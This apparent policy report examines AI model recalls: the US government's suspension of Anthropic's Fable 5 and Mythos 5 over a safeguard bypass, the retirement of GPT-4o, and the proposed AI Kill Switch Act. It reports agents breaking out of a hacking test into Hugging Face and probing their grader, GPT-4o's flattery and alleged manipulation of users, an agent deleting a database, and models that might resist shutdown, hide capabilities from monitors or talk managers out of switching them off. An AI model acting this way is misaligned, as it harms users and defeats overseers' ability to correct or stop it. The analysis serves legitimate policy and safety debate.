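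For most businesses, the burden was probably the work of switching models. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to find every system that called the two models, and to check whether moving to another model required new validation or conflicted with promises to their own clients. A hospital, for example, could switch its purchasing agent to Opus 4.8 in minutes, but might need weeks to confirm that the agent still ordered the right drugs in the right strengths. Individual subscribers had less to sort out, and Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, reported partial refunds for those who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June.

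Repeated recalls could also make later ones less effective. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of American export controls, writes that overly strict controls encourage buyers to switch suppliers and encourage other countries to develop alternatives. Washington can order an American company to withdraw a hosted model, but it has no such authority over a Chinese company.

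### The dispute over the reason

In the directive, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, as Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the method of bypassing Fable's safeguards enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Digital Today, officials had the NSA review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient before they acted.

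Officials also objected to Anthropic's attitude. They told Axios that the company had failed to "honor" an executive order of 2 June (Axios' *They screwed us*, 2026). The order set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government up to 30 days before release. A person close to Anthropic disputed the officials' account, telling Freifeld that the government had helped to test Fable and approved its release.

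Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow and said it had exposed only minor, already known flaws. The company did not think this justified "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that nobody could release a new model under that standard, because no developer can yet make a model's safeguards perfect.

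Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and reported that several weaker ones found the same flaws. Fable had also shown how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but others could repeat them because most of the models were its rivals' or its own public products. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

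Anthropic seems to have had the better case on this particular bypass, but the wider worry about Fable's safety is harder to dismiss. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous for general release without safeguards. Fable's safety therefore depended on those safeguards, and officials had just learned that someone could get past one of them.

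They had about a day to decide whether this bypass meant that worse ones existed. The off-switch game's reasoning about unequal stakes applies to them too. If they saw even a small chance of attacks on hospitals or banks, it was reasonable to pause a product that had been on sale for three days. That reasoning supports a pause of a few days while experts check, but not one of two and a half weeks if the checks show that older models can do the same thing.

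It also does not explain why the government restricted only Anthropic. An official told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. But many observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, because the administration had been in conflict with the company for months and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

### Export law and a model that never leaves its servers

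The directive was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on two powers. One lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

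Neither power fits a hosted model well. A customer abroad types a request and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. The second power is also tied to countries such as China and Russia, but the department applied it to Britons and Canadians.

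The "deemed export" rule could also affect users inside the United States, because it treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether letting someone use a model "releases" it. The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training another model on them. But the rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, access to a model is probably not a release just because someone could use its answers to copy it.

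Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might qualify. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would then have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such answers. Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

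None of this mattered much for the recall, because Anthropic complied before the lawyers argued the legal questions. Export law applies most clearly to weights, which nobody can recall once they have spread, and least clearly to hosted access, which a company can cut off in an evening.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress in July that the order had undergone no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review export licence applications. The government did not publish the letter or its reasons for the order, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Bloomberg published the letter's text on 16 June.

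Two days later, four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to ask Lutnick what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, what would persuade him to restore access, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Customers and developers would want to know the same things, and with an established recall procedure they would have known most of the answers in advance.

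Kessler denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said it rested on an evaluation of the risks. Asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's own testing body. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both Fable's original safeguards and the later ones, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If both accounts are accurate, either the center saw a danger it has not made public or the decision depended mainly on someone else's view, perhaps the NSA's.

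Officials had a good reason to keep the bypass secret, but they could have published the standard they were applying without describing the bypass. California's freeway ban on Waymo was just as sudden, but it was based on published rules. Rozenshtein concludes that if the federal government wants to switch models on and off, Congress has to set standards and a process. The AI Kill Switch Act is one attempt to do so.

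### What changed before the models returned

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June, Lutnick cleared Mythos for organisations named in an annex and left Fable barred, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the clearance covered more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Restoring Mythos first makes sense if the danger depends on who is using a model as well as on what it can do. But the department did not explain how it chose the organisations, according to GovConWire, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

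Fable returned after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks those that look dangerous. In more than 99% of cases, it stops the technique that Amazon reported, and Opus 4.8 handles the blocked requests instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests than before. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints that coding had become more restricted and that Fable refused basic questions in biology. In effect, the change made Fable slightly less useful to the public in order to prevent something that several other models would still do.

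Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, tell officials promptly about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard. These terms come from Anthropic's announcement, so the public doesn't know which of them the department insisted on.

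The most useful result may be a proposed scale for how serious a bypass is, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same. A common scale would have helped on 12 June, when the two sides disagreed about whether the bypass was serious and had no agreed way to measure it. But it would not have settled what score justifies a recall or who should decide. The companies drafting the scale also have an interest in scores that keep their products on sale.

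The recall affected other developers too. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in late June at the government's request. The scheme in the executive order is voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow it. Those tools control who may use a model, so they would do little to restrict tests inside a company, such as the ones behind the July break-in.

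### The Pentagon and the developer's control

The recall came during an older dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and in early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The label stopped the armed forces from using Claude and barred defence contractors from using it on Pentagon work.

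The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) set out in a court brief, and the challenges went to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March. The statute behind the other sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that this court declined on 8 April to suspend that designation.

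The later rulings also differed. In August, the California court ruled that the designation before it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic sought a rehearing on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

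The two results are compatible, because the cases concern different laws and because a government can have a real security concern and still act out of spite. The government's positions on Anthropic's control over its models are harder to reconcile. In June the Commerce Department relied on Anthropic's ability to cut customers off from its models, but in court the government treated Anthropic's influence over those models as a danger.

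Each position is reasonable for the customer or regulator who holds it. A commander who plans an operation around a model has to worry that its developer could change the safeguards or withdraw the model halfway through. The public has reason to want the developer to have that power. A hospital shares both concerns. It would want Anthropic to withdraw a model that had become dangerous, but it would not want its drug orders to stop because the company was in a dispute with the White House.

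A customer could protect itself by running its own copy of the weights, but then the developer could no longer recall that copy. Less drastic measures keep the recall power and make its use less disruptive. A hospital can negotiate a notice period for non-emergency withdrawals, keep a second model ready and practise the switch. None of these measures settles who should have the final say, and the customer may be wrong about who is likely to cut off its access. NSA analysts lost Mythos 5 in June because of an order from their own government.

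## The retirement of GPT-4o and the users who resisted it

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 after three days on sale, but GPT-4o had been the default model in ChatGPT for 15 months when OpenAI removed it in August 2025. OpenAI had complete control of the chatbot and could turn the model off at any time, but after a day of protests it promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users. It did not retire the model from ChatGPT until six months later.

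### Withdrawn, restored and withdrawn again

OpenAI had already withdrawn one version of GPT-4o without much trouble. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update that made the model flatter people, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one likely cause was a new training signal that rewarded replies users had marked with a thumbs-up, since people sometimes prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but people in a small trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released the update.

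By 27 April OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's instructions that night, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which users already knew. The restoration took about 24 hours. The withdrawn version was only days old. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The August removal went much worse. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT, partly to simplify a confusing menu of models. It mentioned the plan in passing during the launch broadcast, while an employee showed that GPT-5 could write a eulogy for the old models (Sherwood News' *OpenAI backtracks on plan to mothball old AI models after user outcry*). Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users had no transition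 period, although developers could still build GPT-4o into their own products.

On 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it back, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement. He also called the sudden removal of models that people used in their work "a mistake", as quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was surprised by the "level of attachment" to GPT-4o, according to Heath's *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* (2025).

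OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement on 29 January and removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that its newer models offered adjustable warmth and better help with creative work, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% share is hard to interpret. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put it at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If the company was counting all its weekly users, the number would be at least 700,000. Free users also could not select GPT-4o. If, for illustration, 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could select it.

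### What the protesters wrote

Three studies examined the protest by collecting public posts. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) gathered English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from the nine days around the August removal. Two researchers read and coded all of them. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared Japanese and English posts from the first 48 hours. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts over eight months and sorted them using GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4o.

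| Study | Posts behind the percentages | Practical reliance | Attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai | 1,482, from 381 accounts | 13% | 27% |
| Naito | 150 | 5% | 58% (78% of Japanese posts, 38% of English) |
| Wu | 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o | 11% | 37% |

Attachment came up at least twice as often as practical reliance in every study, and 6.3% of the posts Lai studied expressed both. The exact shares matter less because each study defined the categories differently. The shares also count posts rather than people, and the accounts Wu studied posted an average of about ten times each. People who post under a campaign's hashtag are also unlikely to be typical users. Wu's sorting of posts needs more checking because only one person has so far recoded a sample of 200 posts.

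*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that research on companion chatbots supports reading the protest as grief, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". Grief explains only part of the protest. In Wu's data, 28% of the posts that gave a reason said nothing else could properly replace GPT-4o, and 29% appealed to users' rights or fair treatment.

The way OpenAI removed the model seems to have mattered too. Lai found arguments about rights in 52% of the posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", compared with about 15% of the others. But only 31 posts used such words, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

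### The users' case

Some users lost a tool they used for work. Lai quotes one who had treated GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice "a huge blow". People had spent months learning which instructions worked with GPT-4o, and much of that knowledge did not carry over to GPT-5.

Retiring GPT-4o also raises a serious accessibility concern, because a new model can be better on average and still be worse for some neurodivergent users. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), citing Forbes, reports that some autistic and other neurodivergent people used GPT-4o to sort out their feelings and put thoughts into words. The psychologist Stephanie Johnson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help such users practise social skills, and that losing it could feel like losing a friend.

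OpenAI also gave poor notice. It gave none in August and 15 days in February, which is hard to call "plenty". According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April. The extra seven weeks went to organisations, which are usually better able to prepare than individuals.

Users had another grievance from September 2025, when Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could move sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. This safety measure was narrower than a recall because it left GPT-4o available for other conversations. But people who thought they were talking to GPT-4o felt deceived when another model answered.

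The case for keeping GPT-4o indefinitely is weaker than the case for better notice. Shortly before the August removal, OpenAI admitted that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Seven lawsuits filed that November alleged that the model manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. If those allegations are true, some of the users most upset at losing GPT-4o were also among those it was most likely to harm.

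OpenAI did not cite these dangers when it announced the retirement in January. If the company had called the model unsafe, users might have accepted a recall more readily, or they might have felt insulted and fought harder.

### How a popular model becomes hard to withdraw

Habit is a model's first protection against retirement, because many people keep using whatever the service gives them. Wu calculates that GPT-4o was the default for 451 days. But a new default can make an old model easier to retire. Once GPT-5 became the default, using GPT-4o took a deliberate choice and a subscription, so fewer people would notice its removal.

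Products built on a model take longer to switch to a new one. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) explains that many website plugins store the model's name as a setting, so someone who set one up in 2024 may not know that it depends on GPT-4o. The replacement costs less per word but reasons before it answers, which can raise the total cost, slow replies and break older code. Customised versions of GPT-4o will stop working on the same day as the original. A hospital that had built its purchasing agent on one would have to rebuild and retest it over Christmas.

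Emotional bonds make people unwilling to switch even when switching is easy. Only 2.3% of the posts Wu could analyse were mainly about alternatives or how to switch to them. Some users instead tried to build their own GPT-4o using the access OpenAI still sold to developers. More than thirty people held a vigil outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on 28 February, and by October a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures.

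The developer has its own financial reason to hesitate before retiring a model. ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o, according to an estimate that Wu cites, and some protesters later posted proof that they had cancelled their subscriptions. If 50,000 people cancelled at $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $1 million a month, which is small for a company of its size. Bad publicity during the launch of GPT-5 therefore probably mattered more to OpenAI in August.

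Naito argues that attachment shortens the time a company or regulator has to change a system without a backlash. The August reversal supports this, but the retirement in February shows that the opportunity can return. The most committed users protested louder than before, but OpenAI went ahead because most people had moved on. A regulator facing an urgent danger could not wait six months for that to happen.

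### A model can be protected without trying

OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on what users liked, many of them became fond of it, and they objected when the company took it away. This explanation is simpler than the idea, mentioned in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, that GPT-4o had "resisted its own retirement", because it does not require the model to have known about the retirement or wanted to prevent it.

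The usual tests for whether a system will accept shutdown don't measure how its appeal to users could delay that shutdown. Even if GPT-4o had obeyed every instruction to stop and never manipulated anyone at OpenAI, its appeal to users would still have delayed its withdrawal. A system that did have the goal of staying in use could exploit the same effect deliberately.

The persuasion experiments don't measure this kind of influence, since someone can disagree with a chatbot about politics and still campaign to keep it. Naito suggests tracking sustained daily use, whether people keep returning after a retirement notice, and how much they say in voluntary surveys that they would miss the model. Heavy use alone would be a poor warning sign, since people also use helpful tools such as calculators every day.

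Similarly, hospital pharmacists who enjoy working with an AI purchasing agent may sincerely defend it after its orders have become less reliable.

### Notice periods, fallbacks and preserved weights

OpenAI has since given longer notice for some models, though not consistently. The dates come from OpenAI's announcements, including *Deprecations* and *Model release notes*, and from Digital Matters.

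| Model | Where | Announced | End of access | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o, the version used in ChatGPT | Developers' products | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
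| GPT-5.1 | Developers' products | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 6 months |
| GPT-4o, remaining versions | Developers' products | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |

The last row shows less notice than OpenAI's policy requires, which is at least six months for developers using generally available models. The company gave no reason, and the January date still stood on 4 December, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026). Published dates help customers plan only if the company follows its policy.

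There is little direct evidence that notice reduces resistance. OpenAI reversed the August removal, which came without notice, but not the February one, which it had announced in advance. But by February the replacements had improved and far fewer people were using GPT-4o, so notice may have made little difference. Notice also didn't quieten the campaign, since Wu found that posting peaked around the February retirement. OpenAI could test the effect of notice by giving randomly chosen groups 15 or 90 days' notice of the next retirement, then comparing how many people in each group complain, cancel or get stuck.

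The evidence for keeping an older version available is somewhat better. The extra six months gave users time to move their work and OpenAI time to build the warmth settings users had asked for. OpenAI now lets large organisations turn on some older models for a limited transition, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Temporary access suits routine retirements, but if the old model is dangerous, every extra month prolongs the danger.

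An urgent recall needs a fallback that people can use at once. OpenAI had one in April 2025, when it restored the previous version of GPT-4o within about a day. Giving three months' notice would have left people with a model that encouraged impulsive acts. Developers could promise long notice for ordinary retirements, reserve the right to withdraw a dangerous model immediately, and say in advance which model would replace it.

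Some users would settle for knowing that the model still exists. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly for as long as the company lasts, and it still offers paying users Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, or at least promise not to delete them. According to 量子位, OpenAI had not responded by October. OpenAI could still decide who uses the model if it only promised to keep the weights, but not if it published them.

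## The AI Kill Switch Act

OpenAI retired GPT-4o when it chose to, but no American law requires a developer to keep a working way to shut its models down. In June, officials had to stretch export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives to fill both gaps. The bill would require the largest AI companies to maintain shutdown controls and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use those controls after certain incidents.

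The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face break-in and the June recall. The bill as written probably would not have allowed an order in either case.

### What companies would have to be able to do

The bill applies to AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that runs such a system only if the company offers it to others, through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The bill would not cover a hospital that uses an AI purchasing agent, but it might cover a cloud company that resells a model, along with the model's developer.

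These companies would need the technical ability to:

- stop inference, meaning stop the model from producing output
- end users' access
- suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk
- shut the system down

Ending everyone's access amounts to a recall. The bill doesn't define "shut down", but it lists stopping inference separately, so shutting down presumably means something more, such as halting training or switching off the machines.

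The Secretary, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would turn these requirements into binding rules within 90 days. The Secretary would have to consider requiring a graduated set of measures, but could leave them out of the rules. A company might slow the model down, limit its users or computing power, disable one capability, suspend the model, or move the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The hospital would care most about the move to an earlier version, which OpenAI made in April 2025 after an update to GPT-4o made the model too flattering.

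The bill also sets no time limit for a shutdown and requires no drills. Anthropic cut off its two models within five hours of the June directive, while OpenAI took ten days in July to shut down the last known version of its research model. Both companies could say they had the ability to shut a model down. The agency would publish shutdown standards, but these would be voluntary and could arrive three months after the binding rules.

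### From an incident to an order

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- a system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
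- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

The bill's examples of loss of control include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, and gaining access to the system's own weights. These behaviors don't count as loss of control if they happen during red-teaming, in which testers provoke a system to find its faults, or during "other structured testing".

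Before issuing an order, the Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records so that investigators could study the model after its shutdown. The department would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data, and report to Congress.

| Step | Deadline |
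|---|---|
| The company reports a covered incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| After an order, the company preserves the records, notifies users and confirms that it has complied | "As soon as practicable" |
| The company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| The Secretary decides | 5 days after the request; silence counts as a refusal |
| The company asks the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order | 60 days after the order |

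A request for reconsideration does not suspend the order, so a company's product could stay switched off for a week while the company waits for an answer from the same official who ordered the shutdown. This is still more process than Anthropic had in June, when nobody had said who would decide or by when.

The Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million for each day it breaks the rules, and up to $20 million for each day it defies an emergency order. For a company that earns $500 million a year from a system, or about $1.4 million a day, the higher fine is nearly fifteen days' revenue. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, it is about 15% of a day's revenue, and the company might decide to pay and keep selling. The Attorney General could also sue, and a court order would probably worry a company of that size more than the fine.

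A clause near the end of the bill weakens all this. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company could therefore receive an order, find that its kill switch does not work, spend four weeks repairing it and argue that it had broken no rule. The clause makes sense for paperwork and minor faults but is hard to justify for an emergency shutdown.

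### Whether the July break-in would count

OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they attacked Hugging Face. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quoted the company's statement that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) presents that statement alongside the bill's exclusion for structured testing. This is awkward for the sponsors because the exclusion might cover the incident.

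The exclusion seems to cover the break-in even if the break-in doesn't count as red-teaming. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, and an environment that agents have escaped from is hardly controlled. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define and which seems to include tests that are not well controlled.

A better argument is that Hugging Face's computers were never part of the test, so whatever the agents did there happened outside it. A court might accept this, especially since the sponsors have said what they meant the bill to cover. OpenAI would still have a respectable case against it.

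The exclusion may fit poorly because of when it was written. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is date-stamped 13 July, a week before OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. Whoever drafted the exclusion was probably thinking of tests that stay inside the laboratory.

It is also unclear whether the bill covers the unreleased model that most of the agents ran on. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others, which would exclude this model. Under the bill's wording, a company has to sell a system to qualify, but its duties then extend to "a covered technology of such covered entity", and the definition of covered technology mentions only the cost of computing. OpenAI could qualify because of an older model that it sells widely, and the bill might then cover its research model too.

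If the bill did apply, the break-in would probably count as loss of control, because the agents sought information about the grader, which OpenAI had not asked them to do. But OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, the deadline would have been 4 August, six days after it shut down the last known version of the research model. The European Union's code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

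Some exclusion for testing is necessary. Testers try to make models misbehave, and if every success led to a federal report and a possible shutdown, companies would have a reason to test less. The bill could exclude only incidents whose effects stay inside the test, and count any that affect people or computers outside it. As written, the exclusion could remove most of the cases that prompted the bill. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) cites models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that broke into outside systems, all during testing. Its only example from ordinary use is an agent that deleted a software company's database in April.

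### Whether the department could have ordered the June recall

In June, officials acted because Amazon's researchers, while testing Claude Fable 5, had found a way around its safeguards. Nobody had reported an attack, and Fable had not resisted shutdown, hidden anything from a monitor or pursued a goal of its own. The government feared what might happen next, but the bill requires that an incident "has occurred".

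Elsewhere in the bill, the graduated measures that the Secretary must consider would apply when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident. But these are measures a company would have to be able to take, and the power to issue an emergency order begins only after an incident.

The revenue test may also delay coverage of new models. Anthropic released Fable on 9 June 2026, so it earned nothing from Fable in 2025. If "such technology" means that model alone, Anthropic would not have met the $500 million test for it. The Secretary could try to count revenue from every Claude model, but the bill does not define a family of models as one technology. If each model counts separately, a model could be on sale for more than a year before the rules applied to it. A model released in January 2027 that earned $500 million by Easter would not come under the bill until January 2028, by which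 time the company might have replaced it.

The requirement that companies be able to suspend a pattern of use comes closest to what the June case needed. Anthropic could have blocked the reported technique without affecting everyone else's access, and it later did almost exactly that with its new classifier. The bill would ensure that a company could do this, but it does not clearly let the Secretary demand such a block before an incident.

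Lieu complains that the export directive had "no defined risk thresholds, no graduated options", and he is right that it was a blunt instrument. But the bill leaves the export powers in place, so an administration that could not meet the new conditions could send another letter from the Commerce Department instead. If Congress wants the new procedure to replace the improvised one, it has to limit the old powers as well as create new ones.

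It would also have to specify whether officials may act on a threat before an incident occurs. Requiring an incident protects companies from speculative orders, but makes the government wait for ten deaths or an act of sabotage. A short pause, ordered on strong evidence of imminent harm and ending automatically unless a court extended it, would have suited the first days of the June dispute much better than either waiting for an incident or allowing speculative orders.

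### What a computing bill reveals about danger

Neither the $100 million test nor the $500 million test measures what a model can do. The cost test, like the European Union's computing threshold, would miss a persuasive model that was cheap to train. Training Llama 3.1 8B would cost perhaps $1 million to $3 million at recent cloud prices.

The argument for a cost threshold is that it is hard to game. A model may perform worse when it detects a test, but it cannot change what its training cost. OpenAI underestimated its research model before the July break-in, and a cost threshold would not have relied on that estimate. But cost works as a trigger only while dangerous models remain expensive, and Anthropic published evidence in December that casts doubt on whether they still are.

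Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released this year, including some that pushed the frontier forward. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good answers. A commenter there notes that Fable and Mythos may still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

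The cost of 10^26 operations depends on the price of chips. Suppose a company can rent a chip for $2 an hour, and the chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. Then $100 million buys 50 million hours, or about 7 × 10^25 operations. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would cost about $70 million and fall below the threshold. If the rent fell to $1, the threshold would rise to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and most of this year's Claude models would fall below it too, even though they would be just as capable.

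These sums cover training alone. The bill counts the computing power used to develop a system, which could include failed runs and experiments as well as the final training. The Secretary would decide what to include, and a broad count might bring many of the cheaper models back under the bill. A broad count would also be much harder to check, because one experiment can contribute to several models.

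According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. A training run of that size would cost about $14 million on the assumptions above. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to catch more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals', because the company believes it trains more efficiently. He also wants rules to take into account what a model can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research.

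Congress could lower the bill's computing threshold without affecting start-ups, since the revenue test already exempts them. The bill also lets the Secretary revise both definitions every year, taking into account systems' capabilities, how companies deploy them and how they release the weights. The Secretary could use those factors to add a test of persuasiveness or long-horizon planning. But the only capabilities the bill names are national security ones, such as hacking and weapons, so the Secretary could also legally ignore persuasion.

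The incident definitions might not cover persuasion either. If an agent talks a manager out of switching it off, nobody has given a shutdown instruction, so the agent has not interfered with one. It might have concealed an intention, but "monitoring mechanism" seems to describe software better than a manager reading a memo. The exclusion for structured testing applies again when a model hides an ability during an evaluation, which is where researchers usually look for such behaviour.

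### The objections and the sponsors' replies

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) finds it dangerously unclear who would activate the proposed kill switches, what they would shut off, and when that would be justified. The House bill does name the person, but it is much less clear about when a shutdown would be justified.

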